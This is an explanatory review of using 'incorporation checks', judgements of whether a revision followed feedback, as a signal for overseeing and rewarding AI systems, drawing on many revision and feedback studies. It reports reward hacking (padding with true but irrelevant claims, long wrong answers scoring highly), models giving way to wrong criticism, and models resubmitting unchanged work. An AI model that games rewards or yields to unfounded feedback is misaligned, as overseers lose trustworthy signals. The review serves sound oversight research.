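# Checking whether a revision followed the feedback, as a signal for overseeing AI systems

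## What the check asks, and why it might be a better signal than a quality score

An incorporation check is a judgement of whether a revision carries out the feedback given on an earlier version. Papers on language models also call this adherence, or addressing the feedback. Language models now revise much of their own output, and somebody has to decide which revisions to accept and which to use for further training. People usually decide this with an overall-quality judgement, which rates a response as a whole, either with a score or by a choice between two responses. Whether a revision followed the feedback is a narrower question, and there are reasons to expect it to be easier to answer, to get more consistent answers, and to be harder for a model in training to exploit. Experiments can test these expectations, and there are also reasons to doubt them.

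Revising a response involves four items: the task, the initial response, the feedback on it (also called a critique or correction) and the revision. The critic writes the feedback, the reviser rewrites the response, and the judge assesses the result. A person or a model can fill each role, and sometimes one model fills all three.

An overseer who holds the four items can ask five different questions.

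- Was the feedback right? The task, the initial response and the feedback are enough to settle this, before anyone revises anything. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICEVAL*, a benchmark of models as critics, call it meta-feedback, and found that models do worse at it than at criticising a response in the first place.
- Did the reviser follow it? This is the incorporation check. The judge needs the initial response, the feedback and the revision together.
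- Is the fault that the feedback named gone? This is issue resolution, and it makes no difference what removed the fault.
- Did the feedback cause the change? This is attribution. One revision alone cannot settle it, because the answer depends on what the reviser would have written without the feedback.
- Is the whole better? A judge can answer from the task and the two versions without ever seeing the feedback.

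Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) combine several of these questions into a single score in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. They explain that the answers to these questions can differ because a capable reviser may improve a text without following the feedback, and sound feedback may fail when the reviser cannot carry it out.

A constraint is one explicit requirement on a response, such as a length limit or a point it must cover. A compliance check is a judgement, by a program or a model, of whether the response meets a constraint, and it doesn't need an earlier version of the response. Much of the evidence on narrow judgements is about compliance checks, so it applies to revisions only as far as a piece of feedback resembles a constraint.

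### One summary, five revisions

Suppose the task is to summarise a newspaper article, which says that a bridge closed on 14 March after inspectors found cracks and reopened in November after repairs costing £2 million. The initial response is, "The bridge closed on 14 May after inspectors found cracks. It reopened in November." The critic writes, "The closing date is wrong. It should be 14 March." In one of the five cases below, the critic instead misreads the article and says that the bridge reopened in October.

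| What the reviser does | Feedback followed? | Named fault gone? | Better as a whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes May to March and nothing else | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changes November to October, as the mistaken critic asked | Yes | There was no fault | No |
| Leaves May, adds the cost of the repairs | No | No | Yes, somewhat |
| Changes May to March, drops the reopening | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
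| Deletes the closing date | No | Yes, in a sense | Arguable |

The October revision passes an incorporation check, so to catch the problem, someone has to compare either the feedback or the whole summary with the article. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured the effect of acting on bad feedback, using 1,080 responses to IFEval, a benchmark whose constraints a program can verify. A judge reported defects in the responses without seeing the instructions, and the model that wrote the responses then revised them. The share of constraints met fell from 84% to 70%. It reached 87% when the researchers told the same model to revise without any report, and 90% when they gave it a perfect list of its failures.

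The judge's reports led the model to repair 90 constraints and break 331. The judge had flagged 185 of the broken constraints even though the response already satisfied them, as in the October case. An incorporation check would most likely have passed those edits. Hiding the whole task from the judge is a harsh condition, but the pass rate still fell by 8 points when the judge saw the user's request with only the constraints removed.

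The reports never mentioned the other 146 broken constraints, which the model damaged while editing something else. Like the lost sentence about the reopening, these are regressions in something the feedback did not mention. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, looked for regressions in research reports that AI agents revised after simulated user feedback. The agents made over 90% of the requested changes (the incorporation rate) but worsened the coverage of 16–28% of the points the research reports had previously covered (the break rate). For requests about content, Chen and colleagues scored incorporation by grading the requested point again in the new report, so they measured issue resolution in the terms used here. A judge looked at the feedback and both versions only for requests about format.

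Deleting the date is the hard case to judge, because the verdict depends on how the critic phrased the complaint. If the feedback had said only that the date was wrong, deleting it would arguably have resolved the complaint. Since the feedback gave the right date, a careful judge should fail the revision. Issue resolution is the signal most vulnerable to deleting an error instead of correcting it, but this seems to be uncommon when the correct value is available. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested AI agents that edit scientific papers containing planted wrong numbers. The agents whose numbers went through an automatic check corrected every planted error except one, which they deleted.

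The revision that leaves May unchanged and adds the repair cost shows the opposite failure. A judge of overall quality may reasonably prefer it to the initial response, even though the reviser ignored an accurate correction. An overseer can't tell from that preference whether the system responds to correction.

The table leaves out attribution because no single row can show whether the feedback caused a change. A reviser who never saw the feedback might still reread the article and change May to March. Running the reviser again without the feedback and comparing the results can test for this. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, did this on answers with planted faults. The larger of their two revisers resolved 95.6% of the faults with feedback and 86.3% without it. Feedback therefore added 9.3 points, but anyone who saw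 only the finished revisions would have credited it with all 95.6%. Feedback helped the weaker, smaller reviser far more, raising its rate by 35.2 points, from 42.7% to 77.9%.

Feedback can also seem to work when its content is irrelevant. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models playing a student with a particular misconception moved to the right answer even when the feedback addressed a different misconception, evidently because they had solved the problem again from scratch. Kim and colleagues controlled for this by giving a reviser critiques written for other texts. Scores on a writing benchmark rose by 0.55 points with the mismatched critique, 0.97 with no critique and 2.78 with the matching one. So roughly a third of the matching critique's apparent benefit would have come from a second attempt alone.

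### Judges, rewards and two statistics

A model judge is a language model that reads some material and a criterion and returns a score, a label or a preference. In a pairwise comparison, it is given two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. Model judges tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so Lan and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted it as correct only if the judge picked the right response both times.

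The same judgement can serve as a reward. The model in training produces responses, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Training pushes the model toward whatever the judge rewards, including responses it rewards by mistake, so a judge that is adequate for occasional grading can still provide a poor reward.

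Two statistics recur in this literature, and both exist because raw percentages flatter a judge when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose revisers follow the feedback nine times in ten. Two raters who each answer "followed" 90% of the time, with no regard to the text, will agree on 82% of cases by luck. Cohen's kappa removes that luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

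Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If the two raters agree on 90% of cases, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, which is much less impressive than 90%.

Accuracy has the same problem, which macro-F1 addresses. The F1 for each answer combines precision (how often the judge is right when it gives that answer) with recall (the share of cases where that answer is correct that the judge identifies). Macro-F1 averages these F1 scores with equal weight. In the example, a judge that labels every case "followed" has 90% accuracy, but its F1 is 0.95 on "followed" and 0 on "not followed", so its macro-F1 is only 0.47. The low score reflects the judge's failure to find any ignored corrections, which are the cases an overseer most needs to find.

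### Three claims that an experiment can test

Calling the incorporation check easier means that judges make it more accurately than they judge overall quality on the same items. The items must be the same because a benchmark of simple constraints and a benchmark of subtle essays differ in much more than the question being asked. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) first used the check as a reward, in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, and gave the basic argument for it. A summary's quality does not depend on the earlier draft or the comment about it, but a judge can assess the summary more easily with both in view. In the bridge example, a judge who has the feedback can go straight to one date instead of having to check every word.

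Human annotators ran into the same difference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had people check by hand whether revisions had resolved a named issue, but gave up on hand-labelled pairwise comparisons because the responses were too long for anyone to track small details and the topics too varied for any one person's expertise. The model judge's verdicts on issue resolution agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.81 on planted faults, but only 0.24 on feedback from real conversations. The planted faults came with a comment explaining the fix, whereas real users often say only that something is wrong, so a judge can't tell what a successful fix would be. The check's advantage therefore seems to depend heavily on how specific the feedback is.

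Evidence from single responses suggests that knowing where to look helps partly because the judge has less to read. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the most relevant 11% of a source document, it kept 98% of the recall it had with the full text. But adding ten irrelevant documents to the true source lowered recall by only 2 to 5 points, so the judge was already fairly good at finding the right passage. They also tried asking whether a response met every constraint in its instruction instead of whether it was good. With this narrower question, false alarms on satisfied constraints fell from 55% to 41%, but the revisions that followed were no better.

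The second claim is that the check is more reliable than a quality score, meaning that different raters agree more often and the same judge gives more consistent verdicts when asked again, because a narrow question depends less on taste. People who disagree about whether a summary is elegant can still agree that it now contains the word "March". Scheurer and colleagues found that annotators choosing the better of two summaries agreed with each other 70% of the time on a selected sample, which is a kappa of about 0.4 if they chose each side equally often. Agreement on a narrower question could be considerably higher.

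It is unclear whether raters agree more on narrow questions than on overall quality, and two studies of single responses have conflicting results. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) concerns practice interviews between medical students and simulated patients. Human raters hardly agreed at all on the naturalness, fluency and coherence of the dialogue, though these ratings covered only 12 dialogues. A model judge agreed moderately with humans on the examination checklist (a coefficient of 0.41, where 1 is perfect) and strongly on the simpler stations (0.85). *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), on the grading of student writing, found that human raters often agreed more on an overall score than on individual criteria. In economics, only 5 of 31 criteria reached even tentatively acceptable agreement. A narrow criterion can still be vague.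 "Uses sources critically" depends more on the rater's judgment than "gives the date as 14 March", and feedback can include both kinds of criteria.

Raters can also agree and still be wrong, since they can share a mistake. When the errors of a panel of judges overlap, the panel carries only as much information as a smaller number of judges with unrelated errors. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) estimates this smaller number, the effective number of independent votes, as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the size of the panel and ρ is the average correlation between its members' errors. For seven models answering multiple-choice questions, the correlation was 0.285, so the panel carried about as much information as 2.6 independent judges.

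A signal is harder to game, in the sense of the third claim, if optimising against it produces less divergence from the real goal. The test is to train or select on each signal while tracking an independent measure of quality. The wider the gap between the rising reward and that measure, the worse the hacking. Overall-quality scores are known to be vulnerable to gaming. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a response that a reward model (a model trained to score responses) placed in the 99.8th percentile. The response was long and proceeded in orderly steps, but it gave the wrong answer and ignored the required format. Extra length and orderly steps should do little to help a reviser if the judge checks only whether "May" was changed to "March".

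But models also hack narrow rewards, by exploiting whatever those rewards leave out. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rewarded a model only for the share of its claims that were true. That share rose by 24.7 percentage points, but a judge comparing the model's answers with the original model's preferred them only 43.5% of the time. The model had started adding true statements that were less relevant to the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found the same behavior in a later training method, whose reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. Rewards that count satisfied items on a list have a similar gap, which *Eat Your Precision* (2026) tries to close by also requiring each part of a response to be necessary and correct. None of these experiments trained a reviser to follow feedback, but the similar failure there would probably be a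 reviser that makes the requested edit as conspicuous as possible and lets the rest of the text get worse. The incorporation check would miss that decline because the feedback didn't mention the rest of the text. People may miss it too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' annotators said they could not guarantee that the revisions they passed were free of regressions.

Narrowing the question doesn't remove taste either, because some of it moves into the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered real user comments for those that should apply to everyone asking the same question, and a model classified only 47.9% that way. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Following that comment serves this user well, but it shouldn't be generalized to everyone who asks for a pasta recipe.

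### Refusing wrong feedback

A reviser who receives the mistaken October comment, checks the article and leaves November alone has done the right thing, but the incorporation check marks this justified refusal as a failure. This is the most serious objection to using the check by itself, because a model trained on it would learn to stop refusing.

Models already give in to criticism too readily in some settings. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told models that their answers to chemistry questions were wrong, whether or not they were. The models abandoned 22–32% of their correct answers and corrected only about 6% of the wrong ones. They treated the comment as an instruction to change the answer and took almost no information from it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes unsupported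 yielding, which is leaving a correct answer under pushback that contains no new information, from rational updating, which is correcting a wrong answer once relevant evidence arrives.

Nee and colleagues turn much the same distinction into a score. They take the rate at which a model accepts a correct suggestion after a wrong answer, subtract the rate at which it accepts a wrong suggestion after a correct answer, and call the difference selectivity:

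| Model | Accepts correct suggestion | Gives way to wrong suggestion | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 8.3% | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.6% | 3.9% | 27.7 |
| Gemma3-4B | 35.8% | 49.9% | −14.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |

SmolLM3-3B adopted every explicit suggestion it received. A check that measured only whether suggestions were incorporated would rank it first in this table, even though its revisions don't show whether the suggestions were any good. These are older or small models, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from revising drafts, but the scoring problem doesn't depend on either. Rewarding models only for resisting suggestions would be no better. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a test of vision-language models, found that Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way least to false assertions but also made the fewest useful corrections, while Grok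 4.6 resisted almost as well and corrected itself considerably more often. Similarly, *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that one branch of belief revision theory drops the rule that new information must always be accepted, because some of it shouldn't be.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often feedback is wrong. Code review gives a rough idea. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer of software changes, to which developers had replied. The developers rejected 56.3% of them. Of the rejected comments, 58.0% were invalid, most often because the fault they described did not exist. For example, one comment warned of an endless loop, and the developer explained that the server already prevented it. A good reviser should therefore have refused about a third of the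 comments that got replies. The share among all comments may well be lower, because most of CodeRabbit's comments got no reply and developers are probably more likely to reply when they disagree.

In the remaining rejections, the comment was technically valid but conflicted with what the developer wanted. For example, CodeRabbit asked for error handling in a prototype whose developer had deliberately left it out. A judge that saw only the initial response, the feedback and the revision could not tell that this refusal was justified, because it would also need to know what the developer was trying to build.

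## How often revisions take up feedback, and whether a judge can pick the ones that do

A simple way to use an incorporation check is to generate several revisions and keep the one that follows the feedback best. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, did this with summaries of Reddit posts. A GPT-3 model wrote a summary, the researchers commented on it, and the model wrote 20 revisions. A second model converted the comment and the revisions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The researchers kept the revision whose embedding was closest to the comment's, then trained GPT-3 on the kept revisions. Similarity is a crude check that can work when a comment describes what the new text should contain, but a comment such as "too vague" doesn't resemble any good revision.

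A year later, Scheurer and colleagues replaced the similarity measure with a direct question. Hired annotators wrote the feedback, the model wrote five revisions of each summary, and the researchers asked the same model whether each revision incorporated the feedback. They scored a revision by

R = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

where p(Yes) and p(No) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers, given the post, the initial summary, the feedback and the revision. The question allows only two answers, but the score is graded, so a revision at 0.9 beats one at 0.6. The revision with the highest score went into the training data.

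Their derivation starts from the quality of a summary given only the post, then replaces that with R on the grounds that quality is easier to assess with the feedback in hand. But this also changes the question from whether the summary is good to whether it incorporates the feedback, which the justification doesn't cover.

### Testing the check as a way to choose

To test the check, Scheurer and colleagues had people rank the five revisions by overall quality and counted how often the chosen revision beat a random one. They tried five wordings of the question, written by a co-author who had not yet worked on the project. In the paper's main text, they describe the question as whether a revision is better than the initial summary, but all five prompts instead end with a question about whether the new summary incorporates the feedback, and only the third mentions improvement.

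| Selection method | Win rate against a random pick |
|---|---|
| Prompt 1: describes a good summary, then asks the question | 55.0% |
| Prompt 2: gives only the texts and the question | 58.0% |
| Prompt 3: introduces the task as judging improvement "with respect to provided feedback" | 56.5% |
| Prompt 4: like prompt 1, with repeated reminders of the question | 55.8% |
| Prompt 5: gives the feedback twice, with reminders | 50.0% |
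| Average score over the five prompts | 56.0% |
| Embedding similarity | 48.3% |
| Longest revision | 65.0% |
| Quality model trained on 5,000 human comparisons (OPT-13B) | 63.3% |
| Quality model trained on 5,000 human comparisons (GPT-3) | 61.8% |

The standard errors are about 3 points, so the differences between wordings could be largely noise. Scheurer and colleagues chose the average because it depends less on any one wording. The average scored 56.0%, only two standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. A perfect selector would score about 90%, because a random pick from the five revisions would match its choice a fifth of the time and count as a tie. The check therefore achieved perhaps 6 of the 40 points available above chance.

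Choosing the longest revision worked better, although this rule doesn't use the feedback. This is probably because 77% of the comments in the training set concerned coverage, which usually means that the summary had left something out. The initial summaries averaged 29 tokens (words or pieces of words), the annotators' own ideal summaries averaged 41, and the limit was 48. A longer revision therefore had room for the missing information but not for much padding, so some of what the length rule rewarded may well have been real uptake of the feedback. The rule would fail if annotators asked for cuts, and a model trained on it without a length limit would presumably learn to pad its summaries. A test of an incorporation judge should still include length as a baseline, because a judge can look competent merely by favouring longer texts.

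The trained quality models also beat the check, but the comparison is unfair because they were trained on thousands of human preferences, while the check had no training for the task. The test also favours quality judges by design, because a judge that always picked the revision most faithful to the feedback would still be marked wrong whenever people preferred a different one.

Training on the selected revisions helped. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 27.3% after training on the initial summaries and 28.9% after training on the annotators' summaries. But no comparison model was trained on randomly chosen revisions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the check.

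### How much of the uptake the feedback caused

A more direct test is to ask people whether a revision addresses the feedback. Scheurer and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether each summary dealt with the most important point in the comment. Separately, people ranked the same kinds of summary by quality:

| Summary | Addresses the main point | Win rate over the initial summary |
|---|---|---|
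| Revision without feedback | 30.8% | 59.4% |
| Revision with feedback, random pick | 49.6% | 63.9% |
| Revision with feedback, best of five by the check | 57.4% | 69.1% |
| Human summary | 74.0% | 83.2% |

Selection raised uptake by 7.8 points, to 57.4%, so the judge could tell to some extent which revisions followed the feedback. If each of the five revisions had an independent 49.6% chance of addressing the point, at least one would succeed for 97% of posts, and a perfect judge would find it. Successes surely cluster on the easier comments, so the true maximum is lower than 97%, but it is probably still well above 57.4%.

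In the control revisions, the model had no access to the feedback, yet it fixed the main problem in 30.8% of cases simply by trying to write a better summary. An incorporation check would pass many of these revisions.

A simple calculation turns the two rates into an estimate of attribution. If feedback never stops a reviser from making a fix it would have made unprompted, the share of successes that the feedback caused is

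(rate with feedback − rate without feedback) / rate with feedback

which here is (49.6 − 30.8) / 49.6, or 38%. If feedback sometimes does prevent a fix, the share is higher, so 38% is a lower bound. The same calculation gives only about 10% for the larger reviser in the planted-fault experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, which resolved nearly all the faults with feedback but most of them without it.

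The control matters more for some kinds of feedback than for others. In the 2022 experiment, 72% of the selected revisions took up at least one point of the feedback, compared with 15% of revisions made without it. Part of that gap comes from selecting among 20 revisions. But the researchers also wrote the comments themselves, with instructions to say how to improve the summary, and a model is less likely to arrive at a specific suggestion by chance than to notice an obvious omission.

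Human summaries addressed the main point most often, although nobody wrote them as revisions. They aren't a clean control, because the annotator who wrote the feedback on a post also wrote its ideal summary and so knew what was missing. Still, they show that a text can score very well on this measure even if nobody revised it in response to feedback.

Feedback raised uptake by 18.8 points but the win rate by only 4.5. The comment addressed a single point, and much of the difference in quality between summaries evidently came from other things.

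### Feedback from a critic who knows the answer

In 2023, revisions could fail to follow feedback just because the model wasn't able to make the changes. Scheurer and colleagues asked models to delete up to three named offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest did so 8.2% of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, so it is more interesting when they still fail to use good feedback.

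Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tried to rule out bad feedback as the reason. A solver model answered a question. If the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback with access to the correct answer and, where the dataset had one, the full worked solution. A filter masked the final answer if the feedback gave it away. The solver then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its context. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks included trivia, graduate-level science, competition mathematics and multiplying five-digit numbers.

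Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what a solver would reach by taking up all the sound feedback. The best solvers finished 15–25% short of that level on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3–8% short on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The content of the feedback mattered, since Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than when the feedback said only that the answer was wrong.

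Jiang and colleagues then had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that Claude 3.7 never got right on four of the datasets. Depending on the dataset and the version of Claude, it labelled between 62.8% and 100% of them as "feedback resistance", meaning that the solver failed to take up clear and accurate feedback. The 100% figures come from few questions, since the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems. Most of the other failures involved faulty feedback. This classification is a kind of incorporation check applied to a whole series of attempts. Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels but only 78% of those from GPT-4.1 mini, so the choice of judge made a large difference.

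"Resistance" is a loaded name for this measure, because it covers solvers that try to follow a comment but get the arithmetic wrong, as well as solvers that ignore it. No solver got above 20% on five-digit multiplication under the rules for hexadecimal numbers, and lack of ability seems to explain that better than ignored feedback. The feedback on that task was also less reliable. On multiple-choice questions, though, solvers often returned to the same one or two options after the feedback had marked them wrong. Crossing off each rejected option would have solved any four-option question by the fourth attempt.

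The researchers tested possible causes and ruled most of them out. Solvers that were more confident in their first answers, measured by the probabilities they gave their own words, did not improve less. Familiarity with the subject, estimated from Wikipedia page views, made no consistent difference. Problems that needed more reasoning steps were not noticeably more resistant to feedback, and different models got stuck on different questions. Making the solvers' answers more random helped very little. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those the solver had already tried helped more, but accuracy stayed below the target.

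### Feedback that states the requirement

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found much higher uptake in *RefineBench*. They collected 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, and gave each one a checklist averaging 9.9 yes-or-no items. Experts judged 96.1% of a sample of 854 items appropriate. GPT-4.1 marked every response against its checklist, and a response passed only if it satisfied every item. Each of 34 models then revised its responses over up to five turns. In guided refinement, the model was told which items it had failed, while in self-refinement it received no feedback and could choose when to stop.

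| Model | First response | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Here the feedback almost certainly caused the improvement, because almost nothing improved in the no-feedback control. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues gave models feedback on only half of the checklist, and the models fixed those items but continued to struggle with the rest. The table also suggests that taking up feedback is a separate skill from answering well initially, since GPT-5 had one of the best first responses but finished well behind Claude Opus 4.1.

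Models took up nearly all the feedback in *RefineBench* but got stuck in Jiang and colleagues' study, most likely because the feedback contained different information. Jiang and colleagues masked the answer, so a solver had to work out what followed from the comment. In *RefineBench*, the feedback came from the checklist that the judge used for marking, and language models had written most of the checklists from a reference answer. An item could therefore contain much of what the reviser needed to write. The scoring also consisted of compliance checks, so the near-perfect scores show that models can meet requirements once they know them, but not that a judge could recognise uptake of a vaguer comment.

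### Newer models

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this difference directly in *Seq@K*, which gives a model several attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. On one benchmark of specialist knowledge, they took the requirements that a model's first attempt had failed and measured how many it met in its best later attempt. The model met 36.5% of them when it started afresh, with no feedback and no view of its earlier answer. It met 36.8% with feedback from a critic that had not seen the grading requirements, and 73.8% when the critic had seen them.

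So revising with an uninformed critique worked essentially no better than trying again without one. A reviser could follow such a critique fully, and pass an incorporation check, without getting any closer to meeting the grader's criteria. Even with the informed critic, about half of the repairs might have come from fresh attempts alone.

Yen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions by how much of the feedback they addressed, using a prompt based on 14 examples the researchers had found by hand. It judged that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some and 22% addressed none. In one case, GPT-5.2 was acting as a side-hustle adviser with instructions to decline off-topic questions. The feedback said it should have declined a question, but every revision still answered it and changed only the side hustle it recommended. Failures were easier to spot when the model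 resubmitted identical work. On coding tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same code in 48% of its revisions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

The 44% probably understates how often models take up feedback on an ordinary task, because tasks that a model keeps failing contribute more revisions to the total. A task the model solves on its second attempt contributes one revision, while a task it fails five times contributes four. However, many revisions that addressed all the feedback still failed the task because they broke a requirement the previous attempt had met.

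Feedback may even make this kind of damage more likely. Chen and colleagues compared specific requests about a research report's content with a bare instruction to reflect on the report and revise it. All five agents did more damage after the specific request. They worsened 23.5–38.6% of the points they had previously covered, against 8.5–20.5% after the bare instruction. (The 16–28% reported earlier averages over the different kinds of feedback.)

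Feedback helps the strongest recent models less, at least on tasks they already handle well. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven models each write complete projects, including code and a short paper. A grader model marked each project on 26 items, and the writer revised it twice. In the control, the writer had the same extra time and tools but received no marks, comments or report on whether the code ran. Averaged over graders other than the writer, final scores were 73% with feedback and 65% without. For Claude Opus 5.5 the scores were 94% and 93%, and for GPT-6 Sol 93% and 92%. The smaller GPT-6 Luna gained more, scoring 87% with feedback and 78% without.

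Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol started at around 90% and had little left to fix, so their small gains don't mean that they ignore feedback. Across all the writers, revisions made with feedback repaired more projects that did not run, but they also broke more projects that did.

Alexander's records also include a rough measure of uptake. When a grader had marked an item down, the writer changed a relevant file in 76% of cases. The item's score then rose in 47% of those cases and fell in 6%. A changed file is weak evidence that the writer followed the comment, since the writer may have edited it for another reason. A higher score isn't conclusive either, because a grader that marked the same final project three times gave scores that differed by almost 4 percentage points on average.

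### How much a pass tells the overseer

The value of an incorporation check depends heavily on how often revisers fail it. Suppose a judge correctly passes 95% of the revisions that follow the feedback and wrongly passes 20% of those that don't. Its verdicts mean very different things at the two ends of the range that these studies found:

| Share of revisions that follow the feedback | Chance that a passed revision followed it | Chance that a failed revision did not |
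|---|---|---|
| 44% | 79% | 95% |
| 95% | 99% | 46% |

When 44% of revisions follow the feedback, a pass nearly doubles the overseer's confidence that the reviser followed it. When 95% do, a pass raises that confidence only to 99%, which hardly justifies running the check. A failed check is more informative, since it raises the chance that the reviser ignored the feedback from 5% to 46%. But more than half of the failures would be false alarms, so someone would have to look at each one before acting on it.

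Selecting among several revisions runs into the same problem. If each of five revisions has an independent 44% chance of following the feedback, then 93% of the time the five will include both successes and failures, and a good judge can pick out a success. If the chance is 95%, all five follow the feedback 77% of the time. The score that Scheurer and colleagues used would still rank those five, but the ranking would have to depend on something other than whether they followed the feedback, such as how conspicuous the edit is.

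## Planted errors: the two judgements compared on the same revisions

Scheurer and colleagues scored the incorporation check by how often it picked revisions that people ranked highly, a design that favoured judges of quality. Don-Yehiya and colleagues instead planted a known fault in each response and checked whether each revision had removed it. A judge of overall quality often did not prefer the revision that had removed the fault. This is the most direct comparison of the two judgements so far, but the judges saw different information as well as having different things to decide.

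### The faults, the revisions and the two judges

The experiment began with 500 difficult prompts from a public benchmark, mostly coding, mathematics and logic puzzles, and with responses by OpenAI's o3 model that the researchers assumed were sound. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each response four times, planting a different kind of fault each time and changing as little else as possible:

- a reversed cause, where cause and effect trade places
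- a crucial omission
- a swapped entity, such as the wrong programming library
- a reversed piece of logic, such as "less than" for "greater than"

In one example of an omission, a database command should delete only inactive users, but the faulty version leaves out that condition and deletes every user. The sentence around the command still reads well.

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote comments on each fault in the voice of a hurried user, and the main experiment used the comment that said how to fix the fault. Gemini 3 Flash (the larger reviser) and Qwen3-8B (the smaller) then revised all 2,000 faulty responses twice, once with the comment and once with only an instruction to improve the response. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 comments from real conversations, after filtering out those that a model considered matters of personal preference.

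A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made both judgements. The prompts in the paper's appendix show how differently it was placed for each:

| | Incorporation check | Quality judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation up to the user's request | Shown | Shown |
| Initial response, with the fault | Shown | Not shown |
| Feedback | Shown | Not shown |
| Revisions | One | Two, in random order |
| Question | Does the revision address the feedback? | Which response better serves the user? |
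| Answer | A score from 1 to 5, and yes or no | A, B or tie |

For planted errors, the check always included the comment that gave the fix, even when the reviser had a vaguer comment or none, so it was rather like marking with an answer key. It also passed revisions whose reviser had never seen that comment, so it measured whether the issue was resolved, not whether the feedback caused the change. The check was not purely narrow, since it also covered whether the revision had introduced new errors.

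### What each judge found

Preferring the revision made without feedback isn't necessarily a mistake, because if both revisions fixed the fault, that one might well be better in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore picked out the cases where, according to the check, only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault. They argue that the quality judge should always choose that revision.

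| Cases | Reviser | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without | Only feedback version fixed | Judge chose it | Judge chose the other | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Larger | 95.6% | 86.3% | 205 cases | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted | Smaller | 80.8% | 49.2% | 574 cases | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real | Larger | 89% | 70% | 215 cases | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real | Smaller | 53% | 26% | 274 cases | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

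The smaller reviser's figures on planted faults are less certain than the rest. The paper's text gives success rates of 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without, but its table for the same prompts averages 80.8% and 49.2%, and another table, which adds creative writing, averages 76.7% and 40.4%. The 574 cases where feedback made the difference are also too few for any of these versions. They are only 28.7% of 2,000, while the success rate rises by about 32 points or more in every version, so some of the smaller reviser's cases must have dropped out of the count. The gain from feedback is large in every version, so this doesn't affect the main result.

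Counting ties as errors doesn't affect the result much either. Excluding them raises the judge's success rate from 54.6% to 58.3% on the larger reviser's planted faults, and from 34.0% to 35.1% on real comments. The choice of reviser matters far more. In a smaller run of about 400 planted cases with GPT-OSS-20B as the reviser, the judge chose the corrected revision 95.2% of the time.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that these errors explain why earlier work found feedback unhelpful. Across all the planted faults, the judge preferred the larger reviser's revision made without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one made with feedback in 27.2%. In the 205 cases where only one revision had fixed the fault, however, the judge favoured the corrected revision by about 112 to 80. The overall preference for revisions made without feedback therefore comes from the other 1,795 cases, and in about 95%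 of those both revisions had fixed the fault. Even if the judge had chosen the corrected revision in all 205 cases, revisions made without feedback would still have led by about 676 to 637.

The argument works better for real comments. The larger reviser's feedback versions lost 554 to 325, but would have won 467 to 419 if the revision that passed the check had been chosen every time only one did. The smaller reviser's result would have reversed too. This assumes the check was right about which revisions had fixed the problem.

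### How reliable the check's own verdicts are

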